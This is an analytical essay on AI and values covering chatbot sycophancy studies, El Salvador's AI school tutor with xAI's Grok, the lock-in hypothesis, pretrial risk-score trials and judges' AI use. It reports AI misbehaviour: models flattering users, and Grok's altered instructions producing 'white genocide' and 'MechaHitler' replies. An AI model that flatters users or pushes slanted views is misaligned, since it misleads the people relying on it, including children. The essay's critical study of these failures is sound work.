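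The largest measurement of sycophancy in later models is Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), which used an automatic classifier to examine 37,657 conversations in which users asked for guidance. It found sycophancy in 9 per cent of them (quoted in Willison, 2026), but in 25 per cent of those about relationships and 38 per cent of those about spirituality. According to Kerns's *Selling Sycophancy*, the model has only one side's account in relationship conversations, and users object to its answers in 21 per cent of them, compared with 15 per cent generally.

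Anthropic used these findings to train its next models, then tested them by having them continue real conversations in which earlier versions of Claude had been sycophantic. In conversations about relationships, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6. Anthropic was evaluating its own product, and its classifier measured something broader than the action endorsement rate, so the difference between 87 and 25 is not a measure of progress. Still, the result shows that a developer can reduce flattery when it chooses to, despite the commercial incentive to flatter.

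Older tests now miss much of the flattery that remains. In *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), several recent models scored at or near zero for caving in to the user on such tests. Yet Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, validated users in 80 per cent of a sample of ten advice requests, compared with 30 per cent for human answers. Instructions to reason through the ethical question in a structured way brought it down to the human rate. With such a small sample, these results are at most a hint.

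*Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) reports that the same model can flatter to different degrees depending on whether people use the public chat interface or the direct connection that researchers and software companies use. An audit done through one may therefore not reflect how the model behaves through the other.

That study also uses a test that doesn't require knowing who was right. Researchers take a dispute, rewrite it from the other person's point of view, and count how often the model clears both parties. If the daughter and her brother each described their argument about the care home, a flattering chatbot would tell each of them they had done nothing wrong. Sometimes neither person is at fault, but a model that clears both sides in most disputes is responding to who is asking.

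Telling users about the problem may not protect them. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) cites a 2026 study by Ibrahim and colleagues titled "Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence". Cheng and colleagues similarly found that people discounted advice from a machine but followed it anyway. If warnings don't work and most users choose flattery when offered alternatives, the remedy has to come mainly from developers or from outside pressure on them. Cheng and colleagues propose that regulators require companies to test models for sycophancy before release.

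## El Salvador's national AI tutor and the entrenchment of values

The chatbots in the experiments so far each talked to at most a few thousand people, mostly for only minutes. El Salvador intends to give every pupil in its public schools an AI tutor. The government presents the tutor as help with ordinary subjects, not as moral education. But a program that talks to most of a country's children for years could entrench values in them even if nobody intends it to.

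### From ten schools to a thousand

The programme began in 2024 with digital tutors in ten schools, according to the Salvadoran broadcaster Canal 12. The pilot later grew to 171 public schools. Its stated aims are better reading, mathematics and critical thinking. The tutors set exercises at each pupil's level and help teachers see who is struggling. Minero (2026) writes in *Nayib Bukele asegura que escuelas con tutores de IA alcanzaron el nivel* that a pupil who can't follow a calculation gets another explanation without waiting for the teacher.

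On 11 December 2025 President Nayib Bukele announced a much larger plan with xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The Associated Press' *El Salvador teams up with Elon Musk's xAI* (2025) reported that xAI's chatbot, Grok, would go to more than 5,000 public schools and a million pupils over two years. According to Infobae, Grok would follow the national curriculum, teachers would stay in charge of lessons, and the agreement provided for periodic audits.

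In March 2026 the World Bank approved a $501 million loan for the wider school reform, which runs until 2031. The bank ties its payments to progress in learning, effective use of technology and stronger institutions (World Bank, 2026).

On 5 September 2026, Bukele wrote on X that pupils in the 171 pilot schools had matched the German and Swedish averages in reading, mathematics and science. He said the programme already covered more than 1,000 schools and would reach the rest within 18 months. The education minister, Karla Trigueros, was more cautious, saying that more than 1,000 schools were applying "components" of it. Estrategia & Negocios' *El Salvador lleva la IA a 1.000 escuelas para transformar el aprendizaje* (2026) gives a target of about 500,000 pupils, half the number in the Grok announcement.

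### Which software the pilot schools used

Many reports treat the pilot and the Grok agreement as one project. San Marino RTV, for example, presented the results from the 171 schools as the first from a national plan to use Grok. Exame's *Bukele troca Bitcoin por IA e cria política extrema* (2026), which draws on reporting by *The Economist*, also states that these schools use Grok to teach mathematics, science and reading. Bukele encouraged the association shortly before the results came out, when he replied to a post by Musk about Grok in Salvadoran schools and promised "fantastic news" (Martínez, 2026, *Bukele anticipa “noticias fantásticas” sobre Grok en escuelas*).

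The dates are evidence against giving Grok the credit. Bukele said in September 2026 that the pilot had been running for just over a year, which would mean it started before the December agreement. The pupils took the test in June 2026, so they could have used Grok under the agreement for six months at most, even if it reached their classrooms the day after the announcement.

*How El Salvador Is Using AI Tutors to Transform Public Education* (2026), published by El Salvador in English, a site whose coverage favours the government, names Grok, Kira Learning and I Hate Flying Bugs as partners in developing the tools. It doesn't specify whose tools the tested pupils used. Perhaps the pilot began with other software and some schools added Grok later, in which case all these reports would be partly right. Either way, nobody can yet use the September results as evidence about Grok.

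### What the results show

The figures come from PISA for Schools, a test that lets individual schools compare their results with those of PISA, the international survey of 15-year-olds. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs both. In the pilot, 1,198 pupils took the test, or about seven per school. Because the OECD designed the test, the results are more credible than marks from a government exam would be. But test scores alone don't establish what caused them, and Exame reports that no independent evaluation of the programme's effect exists. The World Bank, which published a summary of the results and called them very encouraging, is also lending the money for the expansion.

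Trigueros said that officials picked the schools for their buildings, internet access and willing communities, not for good marks, as reported in Infobae's *Programa piloto con IA y tecnología lleva a 171 escuelas salvadoreñas* (2026). Schools with good internet connections and keen parents probably did better than average before the tutor arrived. The pupils who took the test were also volunteers, according to Exame. Bukele acknowledged a selection effect and replied that the state can install internet connections and train teachers elsewhere too, as reported in Diario La Página's *Presidente Bukele aclara resultados de PISA for Schools* (2026). His reply is fair as far as the conditions for using the software go, but it doesn't separate the effect of the software from the effect of those conditions.

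The pilot also gave schools new materials, devices, teacher training and extra help for pupils who had fallen behind. San Marino RTV reports that teacher attendance rose from 76 to 97 per cent. That would mean pupils had a teacher on about 28 per cent more school days, which could raise scores without any AI. El Español's *Bukele logra un 'milagro' en la educación de El Salvador* (2026) notes the World Bank's warning against crediting the AI alone, and Bukele said the same. But El Comercio's *Escuelas piloto de El Salvador destacan en PISA* said the devices and new teaching policies had "directly" driven the results.

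The headline comparison is also hard to reconcile with another reported figure. Tanja Vujičić, who manages PISA for Schools, put the pilot schools almost 30 points above El Salvador's national average in reading, according to Infobae's *El organismo ejecutor de PISA resalta la mejora de El Salvador* (2026). El Salvador in English's *El Salvador’s Ministry of Education Presents PISA 2025 Results* (2026) gives that average as 366 in 2025, so the pilot schools would have scored about 395. In 2022, Germany averaged 480 in reading and Sweden 487. Unless the 30 points refer to some other comparison, either that figure or the headline comparison is wrong. A 30-point lead would still be substantial, but selection could plausibly explain much of it.

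A better test is under way in the Dominican Republic, where a trial randomly assigns mathematics teachers in 400 schools to different AI platforms. Its registered plan, *The Impacts of AI Tools for Instruction on Learning*, gives an end date of January 2027. Lopez and Pineda (2026), in *Improving Student Outcomes through Adaptive Learning Platforms*, report an earlier Dominican experiment in which adaptive software improved learning when it was part of ordinary lessons. Classes that also had tutoring used the software less, so the benefits of the two did not simply add up. El Salvador's programme combines far more than two measures. Several thousand of its schools are still waiting to join, and the government could create a comparison group at little cost by drawing lots to decide the order in which they join.

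None of these figures concerns moral education. Good scores in reading and science are weak evidence that a pupil can weigh two conflicting duties well, and the government's published claims about the tutor include no measure of its effect on pupils' values.

### How a mathematics tutor teaches values

A tutor's choice of examples conveys values. Exame reports that El Salvador's murder rate fell from 38 per 100,000 people in 2019 to 1.3 in 2025, and that Bukele suspended constitutional guarantees and jailed almost 2 per cent of the population, often on little more than suspicion. A tutor teaching percentages could ask pupils to work out the fall in the murder rate, which is about 97 per cent. It could also ask them to estimate the number of people jailed as 2 per cent of 6 million, which is 120,000. A child who did twenty exercises of the first kind and none of the second would get a one-sided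 picture of her government, even though the figures were accurate.

A tutor's corrections can also teach values. *Bukele and Elon Musk Bring Grok AI to El Salvador Public Schools* (The Tico Times, 2025) reports that the same government has banned "inclusive language" in state schools, which includes gender-neutral Spanish forms such as *amigues* for "friends". A tutor that follows the ministry's rules would presumably mark *amigues* as a mistake. One that accepted the word would be taking the other side of the dispute, and one that didn't comment would leave the pupil unsure whether it was correct.

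The problem is easier to see in history and politics. In 1981, during the civil war, the Salvadoran army killed around a thousand civilians in and near the village of El Mozote. Bukele has called both the war and the peace accords that ended it a farce. A pupil who asks the tutor why the war began will get an account that emphasises some causes over others. If the tutor declines to discuss the war because it is "political", she learns to avoid the subject. Such a refusal may influence her more than a slanted answer would, because it gives her nothing to disagree with.

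It is uncertain whether any of this would change what children believe. The experiments on moral advice found clear shifts after a few minutes of conversation, but their participants were adults, and most of the chatbots were instructed to argue for one side. A school tutor would probably influence children less in any one lesson but teach them hundreds of lessons. No experiment has followed children under those conditions.

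### Changing every tutor overnight

A chatbot's answers depend on its training and on its system prompt, the usually hidden instructions that the company places before every conversation. Changing one line of this prompt can change the answers everybody gets from then on.

The joint announcement describes Grok as a system that puts objectivity and truthfulness first, according to Dinero's *El Salvador y xAI lanzan el primer modelo educativo del mundo*. But on 14 May 2025, Grok began telling users of X, Musk's social network, about "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said that someone had changed Grok's instructions without authorisation, and it began publishing the instructions. In early July the company added an instruction not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims as long as they were well supported. Within days Grok was praising Hitler and calling itself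 "MechaHitler". xAI removed the instruction, apologised, and blamed a software change that had been live for 16 hours. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's 'MechaHitler' Grok Backs El Salvador to Bring 'AI-Powered' Education* (2025) raised this episode when the school agreement was announced.

A less obvious change that same month is more relevant to schools. *The New York Times* reported that Grok had told a user that misinformation was the biggest threat to Western civilisation. Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it in the morning. The next day's version of Grok named low birth rates instead. No pupil would report this as a malfunction, because each answer on its own looks like an ordinary opinion.

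These incidents involved the public Grok on X, and a school version could have separate instructions and stricter filters. The audits promised in the agreement could help, but an audit every few months would miss a change that lasted 16 hours, and might miss one that lasted all term if it checked only for offensive language. Schools would be better protected if xAI had to tell the ministry and the public before changing their version, and if outsiders could ask it the same few hundred questions every day and publish any answers that changed.

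### How values become entrenched

Scale is part of the danger. A country's teachers have different slants, so a pupil who has had a dozen teachers has met several outlooks, and her friends have met others. If a million pupils learn from one model, they all meet the same slant, and few of them have a classmate who learned differently, so even a weak slant can matter. Such a system is also hard to abandon, because after a few years the teachers' training, the lesson plans and the records of every pupil's progress will all fit one supplier's product.

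Political control could stop a later government from noticing the slant and correcting it, though scale alone wouldn't. Exame reports that the presidential palace runs the tutoring programme directly, that education ministry officials have little access to the pilot schools, and that the price of the xAI agreement is not public. The legislature approved loans of 576 million dollars for the education programme and a health app without significant debate. Since 2019, Bukele has filled the constitutional chamber of the Supreme Court with allies and abolished presidential term limits. El Salvador therefore has few institutions that could challenge the president over what his tutor teaches.

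The agreement gives both El Salvador and xAI control, since AI Spectrum India's *El Salvador and xAI launch first nationwide AI powered education system* quotes it as making them "co-developers". This could protect pupils if each side resisted the other's propaganda. A foreign company might refuse to teach that the president is always right, and a ministry might refuse to let the company teach its views on birth rates. But a company that wants to sell the system to other countries has good reason to keep its first national customer happy.

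An AI tutor can also record what pupils think. Exame mentions fears that the programme will concentrate children's personal data with the government and technology companies. A teenager who suspects that the tutor stores her questions about imprisoned relatives may stop asking them. She would then find it harder to revise her views, because she would no longer talk them through.

### The lock-in hypothesis

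Values could also narrow without anybody trying to control them. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) describe a loop in which models learn beliefs from what people write, people take some of those beliefs back from the models, and developers train new models on what people write next. Qiu and colleagues argue that this loop can reduce the variety of opinion in a population and may even entrench a false belief. In their formal model, people learn both from their own evidence and from an AI that has learned from them. When people and the AI rely on each other heavily enough, everyone counts the same evidence repeatedly and becomes so confident that new evidence barely changes their beliefs.

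A simpler example with invented numbers shows what the loop requires. Suppose 60 per cent of the writing on a question takes the more common view, and a model trained on it gives that view 70 per cent of the time. Half of the next group of writers take their views from the model, and half reflect the existing mix. The common view's share of new writing is then 65 per cent, halfway between the two. If this repeats, with each new model giving the common view 10 points more often than the writing it was trained on, the share reaches 85 per cent after five rounds.

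Now suppose that half of the writers form their views from experience and from sources the models don't influence, and that 60 per cent of this group continue to hold the common view. The overall share holding that view still rises at first, but it never passes 70 per cent. If the models repeated the existing mix of views exactly instead of exaggerating it, the share would not change in either case. How far opinion narrows therefore depends on how much the models exaggerate and how many people keep independent sources.

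Qiu and colleagues tested their hypothesis in simulations with language models in place of people, and found that diversity fell. They also examined logs of real conversations with OpenAI's GPT models. The variety of concepts in users' messages dropped suddenly after the release of new versions and stayed lower, as the hypothesis predicts. But the logs don't show what caused the drop. A new version may attract different users, or the same users may bring different tasks, and someone who asks about fewer subjects hasn't necessarily narrowed their values. The simulations control for such differences but don't involve real people, so although the hypothesis is plausible, there is still little evidence for it.

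Salvadoran pupils write a tiny fraction of the text that trains the world's models, so they would hardly affect the global version of this loop. A local version is more likely, because xAI and the government plan to build datasets together. If these include pupils' conversations, developers could train next year's tutor on answers that this year's tutor shaped.

### What China and the United States require

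Some governments already write values into the rules for models. China's rules for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to subvert state power. Under a 2024 technical standard, developers must keep a test set of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95 per cent of them. To discourage developers from making models that refuse everything difficult, the standard also requires at least 500 questions that the model should answer, of which it may refuse no more than 5 per cent.

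In the United States, an executive order of July 2025, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. Companies can still sell models with a different outlook to other customers. The order singles out diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that distorts answers, so people who regard those ideas as ordinary fairness will not consider its standard neutral.

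The Chinese rules carry the greater risk of entrenchment, because they cover every public service, so users can't escape them by switching to a rival. The American order doesn't restrict rivals, although a big enough customer can influence what companies build for everyone. El Salvador could end up closer to the Chinese situation without passing such a law, because if all public schools use one tutor, a sentence in its instructions affects pupils much as a legal requirement would.

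### Textbooks and teachers

Defenders of the programme can reply that schools have always taught values. Governments have approved textbooks for as long as they have run schools, and teachers bring their own politics into class. El Salvador's ministry planned to distribute six million new textbooks as part of the same reform, according to El Salvador INFO's *El Salvador’s Education Ministry Confirms AI Integration*. Anyone who objects to a single national tutor because it teaches every child the same thing should also object to a single national textbook.

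This reply refutes the claim that the tutor is dangerous simply because the state chooses its content. The tutor might even weaken the state's control over what pupils learn. A chatbot trained on text from all over the world can probably answer a question about El Mozote even if the approved textbook leaves it out. A pupil who otherwise has only that textbook and a nervous teacher may get her first critical account of the government from a chatbot built by a foreign company.

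Outsiders can check what a textbook teaches more easily than what an AI tutor teaches. A parent, a journalist or an opposition politician can buy the textbook and read the same page as every child in the country. If the ministry rewrites that page, old copies remain in thousands of homes as proof. A tutor gives each child different words in private, and last year's version disappears when the company replaces it. Teachers also talk in private, but there are thousands of them, they disagree, and any one of them can tell a class that the book is wrong. Exame reports that many teachers lost their jobs under the programme, which removes some of that protection when pupils need it more.

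Designers could restore part of what the textbook offers by publishing the tutor's instructions and keeping dated copies of old versions for outsiders to question. They could also have the tutor use Socratic questioning, presenting rival accounts of disputed events and asking pupils which evidence supports each. The designers would still choose the accounts, but pupils would have more to argue with than a single answer.

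Researchers could also test the entrenchment claim during the expansion. Each year, they would ask pupils in schools with and without the tutor the same questions about history and public life, then compare both the average answers and how much they vary. If the tutor entrenches values, opinions should vary less in the schools that use it, and pupils there should become less willing to change their minds when shown good evidence against their views. If the two groups stay equally varied and equally open to argument, the defenders are right that the tutor is no worse than a textbook. The comparison has to start before every school has the tutor, so researchers have until early 2028 on the government's timetable.

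## Risk scores for judges: randomised trials of automated advice

A pretrial risk score estimates how likely an arrested person is to miss court or commit a new offence if released before trial. When some American courts introduced these scores for bail decisions, they gave judges the score in some cases and withheld it in others, more or less at random. This gave them a proper comparison group, which El Salvador lacked when it expanded its AI tutor.

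### What the score takes in and puts out

Both trials used the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a scoring formula that dozens of American jurisdictions give to judges. Arnold Ventures, a foundation, paid scientists to build it. Imai, Shin and colleagues explain in *Triage Score* (2026) that its nine inputs are the person's age and eight facts about their criminal history. It does not use race or gender. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the weights on the inputs seem to come from logistic regression, a long-established statistical method, rounded to whole numbers to make scoring easy.

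The PSA scores the risk of missing court and the risk of a new crime, each from 1 to 6, and gives a yes-or-no flag for the risk of a new violent crime. A separate formula, the Decision Making Framework, combines these with local considerations, such as how much risk the jurisdiction will tolerate, and recommends release or bail. The PSA calculates scores the same way everywhere, but the framework varies, so two people with identical scores can get different recommendations in different counties.

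The judge receives a printout of the scores, the inputs, the events behind them and the recommendation, and may ignore all of it. The judge decides whether to release the person on a signed promise to return or to demand cash, how much cash to demand, and whether to add conditions such as drug tests or an order to stay away from someone. Some people then stay in jail because they can't pay, and others sign the promise but stay in jail because immigration authorities have asked for them.

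### The Wisconsin trial

The first trial of such scores with real judges ran in Dane County, Wisconsin, from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports that court staff calculated the PSA for every case but gave the judge the printout only if the case number was even. Prosecutors did not know which number was coming next, so they could not steer a case into either group.

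In both groups the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest. Lawyers sometimes added details about the person's job, family and time in the area. The researchers then tracked whether each person missed court, committed a new crime or committed a new violent crime. The published results are interim and cover 1,891 first arrests, about 40 per cent of the cases in the trial. Arnold Ventures also helped to fund the research, so the disappointing results are unlikely to reflect the funder's hopes.

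### Counting errors that nobody can see

Researchers cannot observe how people given cash bail would have behaved if released on a signed promise. But because the advice was randomly assigned, Ben-Michael and colleagues can still compare the judge's errors with and without it. They give a weight of 1 to releasing someone on a signed promise who then offends, and let the reader choose the weight for demanding cash unnecessarily.

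In a hypothetical group of 100 defendants, 30 would commit a new crime if released. The table shows how the judge might decide their cases with and without the score.

| | Judge alone | Judge with score | Visible to researchers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released, then offended | 18 | 15 | Yes |
| Released, then behaved | 57 | 53 | Yes |
| Cash bail, would have offended | 12 | 15 | No |
| Cash bail, would have behaved | 13 | 17 | No |

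With the score, the judge misses three fewer offenders but makes four more needless cash demands, so total errors rise from 31 to 32. The score therefore does harm if the two errors are equally bad. If a needless demand counts as half a missed offender, the weighted total falls from 24.5 to 23.5 and the score helps. In general, the score is worth having only if a needless demand is less than 0.75 times as bad as a missed offender.

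The researchers can't see the 13 or the 17, but the number of people who were released and behaved fell from 57 to 53, so they can infer that there were four extra needless demands.

It is harder to assess how the score would do without a judge, because no court in the trial based its decisions on the score alone. But the researchers know what the score recommended in every case. If it recommended demanding cash from 21 of the 75 people whom the judge alone released, and 8 of those 21 offended, following it would have avoided 8 errors and added 13, for a total of 5 more than the judge made. If it also recommended releasing 9 people from whom the judge demanded cash, the total would depend on how those 9 would have behaved, which nobody knows. Following the score would have led to 4 fewer errors than the judge made if none of the 9 would have offended, and 14 more if all of them would have.

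The data therefore give a range instead of a single number. The range is narrower when the judge and the score agree more often, and Ben-Michael and colleagues narrow it further by combining information from both groups. The same method works for any program that can make recommendations from the recorded facts, even one built after the trial.

### What happened in Wisconsin

Seeing the recommendation did not significantly change the judge's error rate on any of the three outcomes. The estimates were fairly precise, so a large benefit is unlikely.

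The judge's decision matched the score's recommendation in about 70 per cent of cases when the judge had not seen it, and in about 75 per cent when the judge had. The share of people facing cash bail was about 25 per cent in both groups. The advice therefore slightly changed who faced cash bail, but it did not make the selection more accurate. A high rate of agreement is poor evidence of influence, because most of the agreement would have occurred without the advice.

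The score alone would have done worse than the judge. It recommended cash in about 36 per cent of cases and would have led to substantially more needless cash demands, especially for people who were not white. For violent crime, its overall error rate was significantly higher than the judge's. For missed court dates, the judge was clearly preferable only if a needless cash demand is considered at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed appearance. Ben-Michael and colleagues tried ratios from 0.01 to 100 and found none at which the score was clearly better.

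They also asked Llama 3, an open language model that Meta released in 2024, to play a Dane County judge. They gave it the same facts about each person as the PSA and asked it to choose between release and cash bail and explain its choice. It too was harsher than the judge, with more needless demands for cash bail. Its overall error rate was also higher, but its rate of missed offenders was not significantly different.

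These comparisons partly measure how harsh the decisions are. Only about 5 per cent of people in the trial committed a new violent crime, so on that outcome releasing everybody would again beat any rule that demands cash from a quarter or a third of people. The judge beat the score on this measure largely by demanding cash less often. The same PSA scores with a more lenient local framework would have led to fewer needless demands, so the result is stronger evidence against Dane County's recommendations than against the score's ability to rank people by risk. The judge also had the police account and the lawyers' remarks, which were not used in the score or given to Llama 3.

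The comparison between the judge with and without advice may also understate the effect of the advice. A judge who sees the PSA score in every other case may learn which records lead to high scores and apply that knowledge in the remaining cases. Ben-Michael and colleagues assume that this does not happen, and limit the analysis to first arrests to make the assumption more plausible.

They also looked for the cases where advice would help most. The best rule they found was to show the PSA only when a defendant scored fairly high for both missing court and committing a new crime, and also had the violence flag. This would have cut the error rate by about one percentage point compared with never showing the PSA. In the earlier analysis, Imai and colleagues found hints that the printout made the judge more lenient with women and stricter with men whom the score rated as risky. The printout had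 little effect on racial differences.

### Stronger effects in Utah

A later trial of the same score in four Utah counties covered 9,855 first-arrest cases. Judges there made the first bail decision alone, from an online file, without hearing from the defendant or a lawyer. They saw the charges, a paragraph or two from the arresting officer, whatever criminal records they looked up and, for a random selection of defendants, the PSA.

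This time the advice changed decisions. Judges released 18.3 per cent of people without requiring bail when they did not have the PSA and 23.6 per cent when they did. The score recommended release for about two thirds of people, so it was much more lenient than the judges, whereas in Wisconsin it was harsher. The rearrest rate among those released changed little. From the figures that Imai and colleagues report, about 12 per cent of people released without the PSA were rearrested within two years, compared with about 13 per cent of those released with it.

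Perhaps the printout had more effect because the rest of the file contained so little information. The judges also disagreed with the score far more often to begin with, so there were more cases in which it could change their minds. The trial was not designed to separate these explanations.

Whether the change was an improvement again depends on how one weighs the harms. People who object more strongly to cash bail in itself are more likely to prefer the decisions that judges made with the PSA. Imai and colleagues also argue that risk scores predict the wrong thing, because they estimate what a person will do if released but not what the same person will do if the judge demands cash.

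A risk score rates two men as equally dangerous if one will steal again whatever the judge decides and the other will steal only if he is released, although bail would prevent a crime only in the second case. It rates a third man as safe if he will stay out of trouble when released, but it doesn't show that if he can't pay bail, he will lose his job while in jail and steal when he gets out. Imai and colleagues propose "triage scores", which would estimate how likely a person is to belong to each of these three groups, or to a fourth group that would commit no crime under either decision.

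This would serve a judge better, but it is harder to support with evidence. Nobody can observe the same defendant both released and on bail, so the analysis has to assume that the researchers know everything that influenced the judges' decisions and might also predict crime. That is plausible in Utah, where the researchers obtained the files the judges used, but much less plausible in a live hearing, where a judge may react to a defendant's manner. Nobody has yet built a triage score for a real court.

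### Ignored advice

The trials found almost the opposite of automation bias. In Utah, when the score recommended release, judges who could see the recommendation still demanded cash about 72 per cent of the time, compared with about 80 per cent for judges who could not see it. A March 2026 review by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found no evidence of over-reliance in the research on courts. Virginia introduced a risk score for sentencing in 2003, and the score's influence on judges weakened over the years.

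These studies don't refute Vos's prediction about a judge with 1,000 recommendations to review, because none involved that kind of workload. Judges also have a reason to distrust advice to release. If they release someone who goes on to kill, the public will find out, but nobody will learn that a particular person in jail would have behaved. Judges might therefore follow advice to detain more readily than advice to release, and a harsher score could produce more automation bias than the lenient one in Utah.

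Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study of 62 judges by Angelova and colleagues, in which some judges who overrode the algorithm predicted misconduct better than it did. These judges paid more attention to violence and aggravating circumstances. Judges who did worse than the algorithm were more likely to jail people with an address in another state, although such an address was a weak predictor of risk. When judges in Virginia departed from the advice, they were more lenient toward some groups, such as married people, and harsher toward Black defendants. In Wisconsin, the judge's overrides were not noticeably more accurate with the printout than without it.

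A court that wanted better decisions would therefore need to know which overrides help. Simulations suggest the gain could be large. Kleinberg and colleagues trained a machine-learning program on bail cases and estimated that following it could cut crime by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9 per cent without more crime. The judges in their data released people with a 75 per cent predicted risk almost as often as people with a 48 per cent risk. But these estimates assume that judges always follow the program. Rambachan reanalysed the same data with weaker assumptions about what judges care about. Replacing every decision gave ambiguous results, but replacing those where judges made systematic mistakes still helped.

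A meta-analysis of 22 observational studies of risk scores in actual use found small reductions in imprisonment and reoffending, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi concluded that the effects are modest at most, but they did so without the Utah results. Those results show a clear effect on decisions, though whether that effect is beneficial is open to dispute.

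### Do people and AI do better together in other work?

Courts are not unusual in this respect. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people working alone, by 0.64 on a scale called *g*, which is close to Cohen's *d*. But the combinations did worse, by 0.23, than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses occurred in decision-making tasks. Tasks that involved creating something, such as text or images, showed more promise, but only about a tenth of the research looked at them.

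MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together* describes an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, in which people alone were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI alone 73 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. The participants were bad at spotting fakes, so they were also bad at telling when the AI was wrong, and they overruled it too often. When the task was classifying pictures of birds, people alone scored 81 per cent, the AI alone 73 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent. These participants knew enough about birds to recognise many of the AI's mistakes.

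The right comparison depends on who is allowed to decide. A website that wants to remove fake reviews could let the AI do it, so involving people lowers accuracy by 4 percentage points. A court that must leave the decision to a judge should compare people's accuracy with AI advice (69%) to their accuracy without it (55%), and would have good reason to welcome the advice. Many combinations that fail to achieve "human-AI synergy" are still improvements for an institution that cannot or will not hand over the decision. The Wisconsin result is more discouraging than the average experiment because the judge did no better with the advice than without it.

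Most of the systems in those experiments were older than today's chatbots. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated and continually updated successor by members of the same research group, covers newer ones. In its results, people with AI outperform people alone by 0.53, across 1,955 results, but fall short of the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35, across the 171 results that allow the comparison. The pattern still holds with generative AI. However, results vary so much between studies that the average is a poor guide to any particular system.

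Better software may not improve risk scores much if the inputs stay the same. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find mixed evidence that machine learning predicts crime better than older formulas, since a few facts about age and criminal record contain few complicated patterns. Llama 3's poor performance is weak evidence about current models, which are much more capable, but a newer model with the same inputs would face the same limit. A model that also read the police account might do better. Judges have started to use generative AI for other work, but neither trial tested it as a bail adviser.

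Changing how judges learn may help more than changing the software. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyses the 74 studies behind the 2024 meta-analysis and finds that most gave people little chance to find out when the AI was reliable. Studies that told participants how their decisions had turned out tended to show better results. Explanations from the AI were associated with gains when people also got this feedback, and with losses otherwise. The pattern is tentative, because few experiments have varied feedback directly. If it holds, bail courts are a bad place to learn, because a judge may never hear what happened to the people she released. A court could regularly send each judge a list of her overrides and their outcomes. Because the list would leave out everyone she detained, it could show her the risks of leniency but not when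 she had set bail needlessly.

Another option is to combine the human and machine judgements, so that no one has to decide when to trust the machine. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes research in which adding a single AI model to a group of human diagnosticians substantially improved the group's answers, because people and AI made different mistakes. The researchers used only written cases. A court could similarly have a judge record her own risk estimate before seeing the score, then average the two. She would still have to decide what level of risk is low enough to grant bail.

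### Value judgements inside the score

Existing pretrial tools are useful but far from reliable at ranking people by risk. In a review that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite, six of them scored between 0.64 and 0.73 on the standard measure, which is the chance that a randomly chosen person who goes on to offend or miss court has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen person who doesn't. Guessing would give 0.5. Calling a tool "accurate" on this basis assumes that it predicts the right thing and that its mistakes fall on the right people.

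Most scores count rearrests or new convictions because courts have no record of undetected crime. Suppose that 20 of every 100 people released in each of two neighbourhoods commit an offence, and police arrest half of the offenders in one neighbourhood and a quarter in the other. The records will show reoffending rates of 10 and 5 per cent, although the true rate is 20 per cent in both. The PSA doesn't use a person's address, but it does count their criminal record, which heavy policing makes longer. Missed court dates are a more reliable measure because courts know who turned up, though the record doesn't distinguish between someone who fled the state and someone who missed the bus.

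A risk score can be unfair even if it leaves out race and gender. Black defendants in the United States are younger on average than white defendants, so a score that uses age can affect the two groups differently. Leaving out gender can harm women, who reoffend less often than men with similar records and may therefore get scores that are too high.

Even with perfect records, a score can't satisfy every reasonable idea of fairness when groups reoffend at different rates. Suppose groups A and B have 100 people each, and 50 people in A and 20 in B will reoffend. A score flags 50 people in A, of whom 30 will reoffend, and 20 in B, of whom 12 will. In both groups, a flagged person has a 60 per cent chance of reoffending, and the score catches 60 per cent of reoffenders. But it wrongly flags 20 of the 50 people in A who won't reoffend (40 per cent) and only 8 of the 80 in B (10 per cent). Someone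 who wants a flag to mean the same thing for everyone will call this fair, but a member of group A who won't reoffend has good reason to call it unfair. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, most research on pretrial scores has used the first standard and found that scores predict about equally well across racial groups, although three of 11 studies found lower accuracy for defendants of colour. Research that compared wrongful flags might have reached a different conclusion.

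The decision about how many needless cash demands to accept for each offence prevented is even harder to see. In a county that uses the PSA, it is in the Decision Making Framework, where it looks like part of a technical recommendation. An arrested person can dispute the result only in part. The printout lists every input and the event behind it, so a lawyer could point out that a conviction belongs to somebody else. This makes the PSA more contestable than a secret formula would be, meaning that an affected person is better able in practice to learn the reasons for a decision, challenge it and have it changed. In Utah, though, the judge decided before any lawyer could speak. A lawyer who corrects the record still can't argue with the cut-off, because it is a county policy. Residents could argue with it if the county published the number of needless cash demands it was willing to accept.

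## Language models in court

A bail score reduces a few facts to a number used to answer one narrow question. Because a language model can read the whole file, look up the law and draft the judgment, it can influence much more of a judge's work, often without leaving a recommendation that anyone could check afterwards.

### What judges use them for

The best figures come from *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026), a survey by researchers at Northwestern University and a serving judge. In December 2025 they emailed a random sample of 502 American federal judges, and 112 replied. About 62 per cent of respondents had used at least one AI tool in their work, but only 22 per cent used one weekly or daily. Thirty per cent used AI for legal research and 16 per cent for reviewing documents. Fewer than one in ten used it for any other task the survey listed,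 such as summarising, drafting or preparing a timeline of a case. Five judges said AI informed their decisions, and two said they used it to make decisions.

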